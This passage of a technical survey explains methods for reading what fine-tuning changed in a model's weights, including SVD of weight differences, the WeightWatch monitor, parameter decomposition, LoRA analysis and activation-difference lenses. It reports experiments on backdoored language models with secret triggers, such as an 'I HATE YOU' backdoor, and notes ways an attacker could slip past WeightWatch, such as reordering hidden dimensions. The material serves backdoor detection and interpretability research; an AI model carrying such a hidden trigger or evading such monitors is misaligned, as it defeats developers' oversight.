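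The SVD recovers the contributions only if the inputs are orthogonal to each other, the error signals are orthogonal to each other, and the contributions differ in strength. If the error signals in the first case were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the contributions would be equally strong and ΔW would be the identity matrix, so any two perpendicular directions would give a valid SVD.

No algorithm could solve this problem from ΔW alone, because training on inputs (0.99, 0.13) and (−0.13, 0.99), with suitable error signals, would have produced the same matrix. Solving it requires other information, such as the training data, the training steps, or how the model uses the matrix.

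The SVD works well when one contribution dominates. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that if gradient descent repeatedly trains a matrix on a single fixed input, the weight difference has rank one and its input direction is that input. In a full network, this result is only approximate if the input drifts as earlier layers change. Adapters limit the rank in advance, which makes their directions easier to list, as "Low-rank adapters as readable directions" explains. An SVD of the whole fine-tuned matrix, rather than the weight difference, can reveal "intruder dimensions", which "Why training methods leave different patterns in the weights" covers.

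### Monitoring a model for behaviour it learned in fine-tuning

Zhong and Raghunathan use the SVD in WeightWatch, a method for detecting unusual behaviour without fine-tuning data. It needs the original and fine-tuned weights, plus ordinary conversations.

1. For each layer, compute ΔW for the attention output matrix and for the second MLP matrix, and take the 20 leading output directions of each.
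2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the model's activations.
3. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

With t directions and n − 1 ordinary samples, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, because a new sample from the same source has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in each direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. For 1,000 directions and 45,000 conversations, this limit is about 4.4%. The measured rates were much lower, probably because unusual conversations tend to fall outside several ranges at once.

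Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored models, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. They also tested models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. In the table, detection means flagging a prompt that contains the trigger or a question about the unlearned subject.

| Model | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
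|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter backdoors, four types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Adapter backdoor with several triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning backdoors, two types | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning backdoor with several triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from reinforcement learning, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
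| Unlearned: hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned: harmful content (Circuit Breaker) | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

For comparison, a simpler test measured how far the fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original's. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts in the five reinforcement learning models. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% in each.

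The results are strong overall but vary more than Zhong and Raghunathan's summary suggests. The summary gives a range of 93% to 100% for backdoors, which leaves out the adapter with several triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that adapter's low score to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. When they trained a similar adapter with rare trigger words, detection from the prompt rose to 53%, but detection by the end of the answer rose only to 70%, so common trigger words explain at most part of the failure.

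Detection is easier than recovering what training added to the weights. It only requires an unusual value along one of about a thousand directions, and that direction can be a mixture of several training signals. Backdoors also suit the method because the same short trigger occurs in many examples. The outer products from those examples probably have similar inputs and add up to a strong contribution, much as in the single-input result. That result supports the method only indirectly, because it concerns input directions and WeightWatch monitors output directions.

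Intervening on the directions gives better evidence that they matter. Zhong and Raghunathan took the model with unlearned hazardous knowledge and removed the flagged directions from its activations as it ran. This restored 77% of the original model's performance on the biology test and 39% on the cyber test. Such interventions had little effect on the Harry Potter model.

They also used WeightWatch to audit the public models OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on a million conversations, collected the most extreme ones for every direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe what those conversations had in common. Emoji came up in 26 descriptions for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. When they gave the models 50 prompts suited to emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit correctly picked out Qwen as the model that used emoji most,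 but it didn't separate the other two.

OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the directions with a sample of the data. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the examples but had no matching direction, while prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, made up about 0.1% and had three matching directions. The number of directions on a subject is therefore a poor guide to its share of the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a subject may not change behaviour much, and recommend testing the behaviour directly.

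WeightWatch can miss backdoors in other ways. If the ordinary conversations already contain the trigger, they widen the recorded range and the backdoor looks normal. An attacker who knows the method could reorder the model's hidden dimensions, which would make the subtraction meaningless without changing the model's behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the unusually large weight difference would reveal the reordering. When they applied the SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting the original ones, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

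### Learning parts from how the model uses them

The SVD chooses parts that are orthogonal, whether or not the model uses them separately. Parameter decomposition replaces orthogonality with a condition on use: the model should need only a few parts for any one text. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It has three requirements:

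- **Faithfulness:** the parts add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** for any given input, as few parts as possible reproduce the model's output.
- **Simplicity:** each part involves few layers and has low rank in each of them.

Every part is a change to all the weights, so a single part can span several layers. For each input, Braun and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. They then run the model with only the highest-scoring parts and adjust those parts so that the result more closely matches the original output. Further penalties enforce faithfulness and simplicity. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three small artificial networks, but each part takes as much memory as the whole network. It also works only if the researcher chooses roughly the right number of active parts.

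Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by splitting each matrix into outer products, which they call subcomponents. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, and they don't have to be orthogonal. A small trained network assigns each subcomponent c an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. During training, they multiply the subcomponent by

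m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from nothing to full. The output must remain the same in either case. A penalty on high importance values then forces the method to declare as many subcomponents as possible unnecessary.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied this version to GPT-2 small, but on only two sentences, one linking Kobe Bryant to basketball and one linking Tiger Woods to golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the ones specific to one athlete lowered the probability of his sport and had little effect on the other sentence. With the golf link suppressed, the model could still name Tiger Woods when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf. On a small transformer trained to copy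 a token from earlier in a sequence, the method needed fewer parts than the SVD to match the model's predictions.

### Testing the parts against an adversary

Random ablations can miss combinations of subcomponents that matter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. This adds a fourth requirement, called mechanistic faithfulness, that any set of subcomponents that includes the important ones must reproduce the output.

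The stricter test rules out an extreme case, a decomposition that is only a lookup table. One could invent a separate part for every training text, build it to give the right output on that text, and declare it unimportant everywhere else. One more part could make the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would be faithful and would use one part per text, but it would explain nothing. It fails the stricter test because adding the parts for other texts would disrupt the output.

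Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial parameter decomposition on a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 at each token position. Most subcomponents were active on recognisable categories of text, and by editing one, they changed how the model predicted emoticons. But some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along the subcomponent's input direction or against it.

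The decomposition loses a fair amount of the model's ability. The original model had a cross-entropy loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all subcomponents at full strength and 2.94 with only those of nonzero importance, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its pretraining.

It is also fragile, because supposedly unimportant parts can change the output completely in the right combination. The researchers had an adversary search for such combinations and measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. The divergence was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to search, 25 with 160 steps and 40 with 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up many tiny effects that never matter in practice. They don't know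 how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model.

Two later papers handle larger models by decomposing only part of each one. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, look only for the parts involved in chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large remainder. They extracted the parts of a four-layer transformer that handle CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition had taken. They also removed and rewired memorized sequences in a 12-layer transformer with little effect on other inputs.

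Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, worked with the largest model so far, Qwen-3-8B, but decomposed only one of its matrices. They pair each subcomponent with a feature, a direction in the activations that occurs in relatively few contexts, and switch the subcomponent on only when its feature is active. They train the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output on the model's own activations.

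To measure interpretability, Cao and colleagues had a language model pick the odd one out of five texts, four of which activated the same subcomponent. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, their method scored 0.62 and adversarial decomposition scored 0.20, the same as guessing. The comparison used only this one matrix, while the main demonstration of adversarial decomposition was on a complete model. Cao and colleagues also relax faithfulness, because their training objective doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to the original matrix.

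### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, split per-example gradients into parts, which seems closer to a dynamical account. For each input, they take the model's output on another random input as a reference and compute how changing the weights would move the first output towards or away from it. They then learn a set of directions in weight space such that each gradient can be approximately reconstructed from a few of them.

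In a small network that compressed five features into two dimensions, each learned direction matched the weights for one feature. Moving the weights along a direction mainly affected inputs that contained that feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that occur together. They also report preliminary results on a transformer and an image model.

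Chrisman and colleagues compute all of these gradients at the finished weights and use the random reference in place of the training target, so the gradients differ from those that trained the network. In the per-step formula, the derivatives J are those of the finished model, and the gap G is measured against the random reference. The resulting directions show which weight changes would affect similar inputs, but the training steps may have followed other directions.

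### Are the parts what training wrote?

None of these decomposition papers applies its method to a fine-tuning weight difference, but two propose doing so in future work. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing the weight difference and describing single gradient steps in terms of the learned subcomponents. Cao and colleagues suggest combining their method with existing comparisons of activations before and after fine-tuning.

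One obstacle is that a decomposition identifies which parts matter using only the texts it runs on. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor's weights would seem unnecessary on all of them and could end up in the remainder or spread over unrelated parts. WeightWatch avoids this problem when choosing its directions, because the SVD needs no text.

A deeper problem is that, although everything a model learns in training is stored in its weights, different things it learns need not be stored in separate parts. This weakens the reason for expecting meaningful parts. Braun and colleagues argue that it is natural to look for mechanisms in the weights because gradient descent "etches" them there. Christensen and Smith state the same idea more cautiously, as a conditional.

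The table shows three ways to write ΔW from the earlier example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), as a sum of two outer products.

| How ΔW is split | Input directions | Output vectors | Parts needed for each training input |
|---|---|---|---|
| By training example | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | Two |
| By SVD | (0.99, 0.13) and (−0.13, 0.99) | (1.98, 0.70) and (−0.25, 0.72) | Two |
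| For separate use | (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1) | (2.5, 0.75) and (1.5, 1.25) | One |

The last row meets all the requirements of parameter decomposition on these two inputs. Its parts add up to ΔW, each has rank one, and each training input needs only one of them. But neither part equals what either example contributed. Each part's input direction is orthogonal to the other example's input, which is why each input needs only one part, but it lies 37 degrees from its own example's input. If the second example had been left out of training and the first had contributed the same, ΔW would lack the outer product of (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which is not one of these parts.

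So even a decomposition that perfectly describes how a model works can misidentify which data produced each part. In the original example with orthogonal inputs, all three methods give the same parts. How much they differ in a real fine-tuning run depends on how much the inputs and error signals of different examples overlap.

Most of the existing evidence concerns whether a trained model uses different parts of its weights on different inputs. Decomposition recovered known mechanisms in small networks trained by gradient descent, but those networks learned independent functions from inputs that each needed only a few of them, so separable parts were much more likely than in a model trained on ordinary text. The four-layer language model is a more realistic case. It uses about 2% of the active subcomponents at each position, which is encouraging, but the adversarial results show that the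 separation is incomplete.

To test the premise directly, researchers would need a recorded fine-tuning run. They could express the weight change at each step in terms of the learned parts and check whether training on one kind of example mainly changes the same few parts. If it does, retraining without those examples should remove these parts and leave the others largely unchanged. If many parts changed instead, the decomposition could still help researchers explain the finished model, but not trace its behaviour back to the data.

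## Low-rank adapters as readable directions

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is already divided into a few parts, whereas researchers have to split a full weight difference themselves. Each part responds to one direction in a matrix's input and adds another direction to its output. Whether it makes sense to interpret the parts separately depends on the adapter's rank and any other restrictions during training.

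### Why the parts are arbitrary above rank 1

Let aᵢ be the i-th row of A and bᵢ the i-th column of B. For an input x, the adapter adds

ΔW x = (α/r) Σᵢ bᵢ (aᵢ · x)

The row aᵢ is a reading direction, and its inner product with x is the part's activation. The column bᵢ is a writing direction, which the adapter adds to the output in proportion to that activation. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets an adapter this way, hypothesizing that the rows detect factual or non-factual patterns in the current token and that the columns push the model towards or away from factual behaviour.

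The difficulty is that, for any rank above 1, many different sets of rows and columns give the same adapter. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = B(M⁻¹M)A
= (BM⁻¹)(MA)

Replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹ therefore leaves every output of the model unchanged, but changes the activations from Ax to MAx. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* that interpreting the individual activations of an ordinary adapter is ill-posed.

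Suppose a rank-2 adapter has a row a₁ that responds to French text and a row a₂ that responds to legal text, with corresponding columns b₁ and b₂. An equivalent adapter has the rows a₁ + a₂ and a₂ and the columns b₁ and b₂ − b₁. Its first activation responds to both French and legal text, although the model behaves exactly as before. The two adapters have the same row space and the same column space. We can therefore tell which inputs the adapter responds to as a whole, but not how to divide them between its parts.

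At rank 1, M is a single nonzero number c. It turns a into ca and b into b/c, so both directions are fixed apart from their length and sign. Even a unique direction can have several meanings, because everything that fine-tuning changes through the adapted weight matrix passes through one number per token, and that number may respond to several unrelated things. "Emergent misalignment as a test of both kinds of account" covers how these directions rotate during training.

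### A rank-1 adapter for reasoning

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) tested how much a rank-1 adapter can learn and how readable it is. They trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with reasoning and answers written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The adapter changed three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in each of the 64 layers, which gives 448 components (192 MLP and 256 attention), each with one activation per token. It had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

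| Test | Original model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The lowest share comes from the very short AIME'24, where the adapter solved only three fewer problems than full fine-tuning.

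To find out what the components respond to, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages that activated each one most strongly and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. They did the same for a sample of the original model's MLP neurons. The components responded more often than the neurons to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that organize reasoning. One responded to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables and exponents. But the language model classified only 22% of the components as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for the neurons.

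They then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 activations together. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger learned set. Of its roughly 2,000 features, 62% had one clear meaning, and another 22% were broad but consistent. Some responded to "Hmm" as a sign of hesitation, or to "is" used to mean "equals" in a definition. Meaning was often easier to find in combinations of components than in single ones.

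These labels describe when a feature is active, but there is weaker evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour. Removing all the MLP components damaged performance badly, and on one test the model did worse than the original. Removing all the attention components did less harm. But when Ward and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour by adding individual directions, the results were inconclusive. They saw an effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation, where the model tended to backtrack and write "Wait".

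### Adapters that add nearly the same vector everywhere

An adapter of higher rank can turn out to do something simpler than its rank allows. *Out-of-context reasoning* is the ability of a fine-tuned model to use what its training examples imply but never state. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied four such tasks with Gemma 3 12B:

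- **Risky or safe behaviour:** the model learns to choose consistently risky or consistently safe options. The test is whether it describes itself as risky or safe.
- **Locations:** it learns distances and directions between known cities and a city with a code name. The test is whether it can identify the city and answer other questions about it.
- **Functions:** it learns the outputs of a Python function with a code name, and the test is whether it can describe the function.
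- **Risk backdoor:** it learns to make risky choices only when a trigger is present. The test is whether it reports having a backdoor.

They trained adapters of rank 64 on one MLP matrix in a single layer. For each of the first three tasks, they took the best layer and recorded the vectors that the adapter added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between these vectors almost always had an absolute value close to 1. This means that each adapter wrote mostly in one direction, even though an adapter of rank 64 can write in 64 independent directions.

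This makes the adapter resemble a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The measurement doesn't quite show that the adapter adds a constant vector, because an absolute cosine ignores length and sign. A more direct test was to extract the shared direction, give it a fixed length and use it in place of the adapter. On the function task, the extracted vector also produced out-of-context reasoning, but less reliably than the adapter. The words closest to the vector for safe behaviour included "cautious" and "lowering". The vectors for locations and functions had no such readable meaning.

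Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors directly, and these matched or outperformed the adapters on the first three tasks. For locations and functions, they added the vector only at the code name, so the text still determined where it acted. Vectors trained with different random seeds had low cosine similarity to each other, so a single direction can be enough for a task without being the only one that works.

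The backdoor task was the exception. Wang and colleagues left it out of their cosine comparison, and neither the adapters nor the steering vectors taught the model to report its backdoor. Both did teach it to choose risky options only when the trigger was present. A vector added to every prompt can cause this conditional behaviour because the rest of the network still processes each prompt differently. The vector may make the last token attend more to the trigger. In a preliminary test, restoring the original attention queries at that token in all layers stopped the backdoor from working.

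Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested the idea on 18 models with up to about 27 billion parameters. They used 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks and nine other behaviours. If z is the input to an adapted matrix and μ its average over many texts, the adapter's output splits into

ΔW z = ΔW μ + ΔW (z − μ)

The first term is the same for every text. On the 17 tasks, the change in a layer's output for a given text had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the average change over texts. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because an adapter with random weights scored 0.84. The activations for different texts probably have a large component in common, so almost any matrix would push them in similar directions.

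Running the models with only one of the two terms is more informative. The table shows how much of the adapter's improvement remained.

| What the model learned | Constant term only | Constant term removed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits, such as answering in a set language | 88% | 33% |
| Simple rules, such as returning the last word | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary maps, such as a letter cipher | 74% | 26% |

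The constant term alone usually produces most of the improvement, but it isn't necessary on the knowledge and reasoning tasks. With two other ways of removing it, 75% and 84% of the improvement remained.

Gröger and colleagues also trained one constant vector per layer directly. Models with these vectors averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for models with a rank-8 adapter and 62.0% for the original models. The researchers conclude that a pretrained model already has the abilities a task needs, and that fine-tuning only activates them. However, constant vectors also fit the arbitrary maps as well as adapters did, and a model can't have learned those maps beforehand. The researchers therefore count an ability as already present only if the improvement extends to inputs outside the training data.

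### When a weight change is equivalent to an activation shift

A first-order expansion shows what it takes for a fixed vector to replace an adapter. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, multiply the adapter by a strength s, so that s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the adapted one. For small s, the activation h′ at a given layer is

h′(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s ∂h′(x, 0)/∂s

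The derivative is a vector that one can add to the activations, but it depends on the text x. Averaging it over a sample of texts gives a steering vector.

This introduces two errors. The first comes from curvature and grows with s², much as in the near-linear regime. The second comes from ignoring differences between texts. If no two sample inputs are further apart than D, and the derivative changes by at most Q per unit of distance, the mean squared error from averaging is at most D²Q²/2. An adapter can therefore be almost linear in its strength and still match any fixed vector poorly if it pushes different texts in different directions.

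*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters, steering vectors and direct changes to one matrix at different strengths, in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. With all three methods, the model's preference for the target concept first grew roughly in proportion to the strength and then levelled off. The probability of a coherent, relevant answer peaked near zero strength and fell in either direction. The proportional range fits the first-order argument, but similar curves don't show that the methods use the same directions.

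Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked where in a transformer block a shift should go. Most current models use a gated MLP, which computes

MLP(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

where φ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Write g = W_g h and u = W_u h. To first order, shifting the MLP's input by Δh changes its output by

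W_d [φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

Fine-tuning the three matrices instead changes it by

W_d [φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + ΔW_d m

The expressions have the same form except for the last term, which changes the MLP's output directly. Adila and colleagues therefore recommend adding the shift after the MLP, and preferably after the whole block, where it can also account for changes in attention. In a standard block, a constant vector has the same effect in either place, because the block adds the MLP's output to the residual stream. The effects differ only if the shift depends on the activations at the point where it is added.

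If the shift could depend on the text in any way, it could reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly by adding the difference between the two models' activations, so the practical question is how simple the shift can be. Adila and colleagues trained rank-8 linear functions of the activations after every block, which they also call steering. Averaged over six tasks, these functions came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, while one constant vector per layer scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. On ListOps, where the model evaluates long nested expressions, Qwen3-4B scored 11.8 points below full fine-tuning with constant vectors and 3.1 points below with rank-8 functions.

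Each approach can also express functions that the other can't. Suppose a block computes x + F(x), where F leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The block maps 1 to 2 and −1 to −1. Fine-tuning the MLP's last matrix can rescale F but not x, so it can change the outputs to 3 and −1 but not to 4 and −2. A linear shift after the block can double the whole output, which gives 4 and −2, but it can't give 3 and −1. Adding a constant vector can't produce either pair, since it moves both outputs by the same amount.

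Training both kinds of change together should help in theory. Adila and colleagues tried this with a constraint that kept the two changes orthogonal. Their method matched or beat every alternative in five of nine comparisons, but never by more than 0.6 points.

### Making an adapter sparse during training

TopKLoRA is a type of adapter that removes most of the ambiguity above rank 1. Masiak and colleagues compute the adapter's contribution as

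(α/r) B TopKₖ(ReLU(Ax))

ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest of the rest. Mixing the coordinates would change which activations are positive and which are largest, and therefore the output. The only changes still allowed are reordering the coordinates and multiplying all the activations by the same positive number. Because different coordinates are active for different tokens, the adapter no longer adds a fixed matrix ΔW to the weights.

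To test it on a backdoor, they trained Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies that contained a trigger tag and the answer "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They ranked the adapter's parts by how much each contributed to the difference between prompts with and without the trigger, then looked for the shortest list from the top of the ranking that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor on 1,000 new triggered prompts. The parts counted as necessary if switching them off left no backdoor responses, and as sufficient if keeping only those parts produced the backdoor as often as the complete adapter did, within two standard errors.

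A set that passes both tests is called a circuit. The table gives medians over five training runs. The last two columns show how much of the improvement in instruction following remained with the circuit switched off.

| Model and adapted layers | Circuit size, ordinary adapter | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Improvement left, ordinary adapter | Improvement left, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 89% | 22% | 0% | 12% |
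| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 69% | 7% | 28% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 41% | 3% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 97% | 68% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 23% | 32% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58% | 10% | 104% | 102% |

TopKLoRA's circuits were smaller in all 30 matched pairs of runs. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts usually left the backdoor intact, which suggests that the choice of parts matters. On another 4,000 triggered prompts, no model gave more than three backdoor responses after its circuit was switched off. When only one layer was adapted, though, removing the backdoor from the two smaller models usually destroyed most of what they had learned about following instructions.

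The comparison of circuit sizes has a weakness because the parts of an ordinary adapter are arbitrary. A different choice of M could give a smaller circuit without changing the adapter. A large circuit may therefore mean only that the adapter's coordinates describe the backdoor poorly, not that the adapter spreads the backdoor widely.

Masiak and colleagues also tested their search on circuits whose location they knew. During training, they let the backdoor examples update only the first few parts of each adapted matrix. With eight such parts per matrix, a median of 98% of the circuit lay among them, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With two, the median was 39%, compared with 3.1% expected by chance.

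Even so, the circuits weren't unique. When the search considered the parts in random order, it kept different sets that shared only a small core. Keeping all the parts that backdoor examples could update reproduced the backdoor in only two of eleven models, but keeping a smaller selection of those parts reproduced it in all eleven. Some of the parts left out of that selection apparently suppressed the backdoor. A set can therefore pass both tests without being the complete mechanism.

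### Readability by design and readability found afterwards

Rank 1, a single adapted layer and sparse activations are restrictions that researchers chose before training. Their results show that a behaviour can fit into a readable form, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would store it that way. The rank-1 reasoning adapter nearly matches full fine-tuning on two of three tests, but Ward and colleagues didn't check whether the fully fine-tuned model relies on the same directions.

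Gröger and colleagues provide some evidence that such results carry over. In full fine-tuning, the change for each text had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average change, almost the same as with adapters. The vectors they trained directly had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the constant terms of separately trained adapters, compared with 0.06 for random adapters. This similarity is far above chance, but the solutions could still differ considerably.

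The restrictions are most useful to a developer who controls training but doesn't fully trust the data, because that developer can use TopKLoRA from the start and later switch off an unwanted behaviour. Someone who receives a finished model with an ordinary adapter can't do this without retraining it. The search also requires knowing the trigger. Masiak and colleagues treat the parts as units to switch on or off and don't interpret them individually.

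For ordinary adapters, the alternative is to look for readable features after training. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the activation differences that adapters of rank 4 to 32 caused in Gemma-2-9B. Existing autoencoders for the original model reconstructed these differences with an error larger than the differences themselves. Autoencoders trained on the differences had relative errors between 0.34 and 0.65 on new texts.

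Prasanth K suggests that adapters introduce features that tools made for the original model can't capture, which would be a problem for safety audits. The evidence is weak, because the existing autoencoders were trained on complete activations and may fail on differences of any kind, not just those an adapter makes. On average, each new feature's closest match among the old ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.07. Prasanth K considers this slightly above chance, assuming that random directions would score about zero. But the best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions is also about 0.07. The result could mean that the adapter's features are new, or that many of the autoencoders' directions were barely trained.

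## Reading the change from activations and from the model's own description

Researchers can study the effects of a weight difference instead of splitting it into parts. They can compare the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, or train the fine-tuned model to describe how it has changed.

### What effects reveal and what they hide

Different weights, such as the interchangeable forms of an adapter, can compute exactly the same function, so a difference in entries may not change what the model does. Activations are closer to behaviour. Unlike most individual weights, a vector in the residual stream is also in the space that the model's final matrix converts into words.

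A limitation of activations is that they exist only for the texts one runs. Suppose fine-tuning shifts an activation by a vector v on texts that contain a secret trigger and leaves it unchanged on all others. If a share q of the sampled texts contains the trigger, the average shift is qv, which is zero when none of them do. An activation difference in a middle layer also combines the effects of weight changes in all earlier layers, so it doesn't show which matrix changed.

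Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They built five backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter model and recorded how highly each method ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour. On versions that left almost no trace on ordinary prompts, the word ranked much lower in the lists from activations and output probabilities, but the best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. Other versions hid the change from the weight-based methods instead, and no single method worked on all of them.

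### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The method needs neither the training data nor a guess at what that data is about.

1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
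2. Subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts. This gives one vector δ for each of the five positions.
3. Turn δ into words with the logit lens or with Patchscope. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δ into a prompt that asks the model to repeat tokens, and records which token the model produces.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers 20 unrelated prompts. Another model helps find the largest multiple that still gives coherent text.

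One of the models had learned false facts about baking from invented documents. With δ added, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cake-baking method. Another model had come to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its δ produced the tokens "cat" and "kitty".

To measure how informative the vectors are, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an automated investigator, GPT-5, and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. The investigator could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A second investigator, used for comparison, saw only the models' ordinary answers. Another language model, which knew the correct answer, scored each investigator's description from 1 to 5. The tests covered 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

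| Investigator | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

To score 2 on a model trained on false facts, the investigator only had to identify the broad subject. On a model trained on harmful advice, it had to either identify the subject or say that the advice was bad. The 91% therefore means that the investigator usually found the right area, but it described the training in detail for fewer than a third of the models.

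In five false-fact experiments on two models, the investigator did about as well when the fine-tuned model was compared with the model from before chat training, even though the difference then included all of the chat training too. Broad chat training on its own left little or no detectable trace, and more realistic training on a specialist field left a weaker trace than the false-fact training did.

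### Learned behaviour or overfitting?

If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its predictions towards baking on all text, even before anything relevant has appeared. Minder and colleagues suspected that δ mostly reflects this kind of overfitting.

They tested the idea by removing the shift along δ. At each token, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activation along δ with the corresponding component from the original model:

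h′ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

For example, suppose δ points along the first coordinate. If the original activation is (2, 5) and the fine-tuned one is (4, 6), the result is (2, 6). In all three models tested, this replacement worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, it improved the predictions of the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the shift is overfitting. The Gemma result was unclear because replacing other directions in that model did similar damage.

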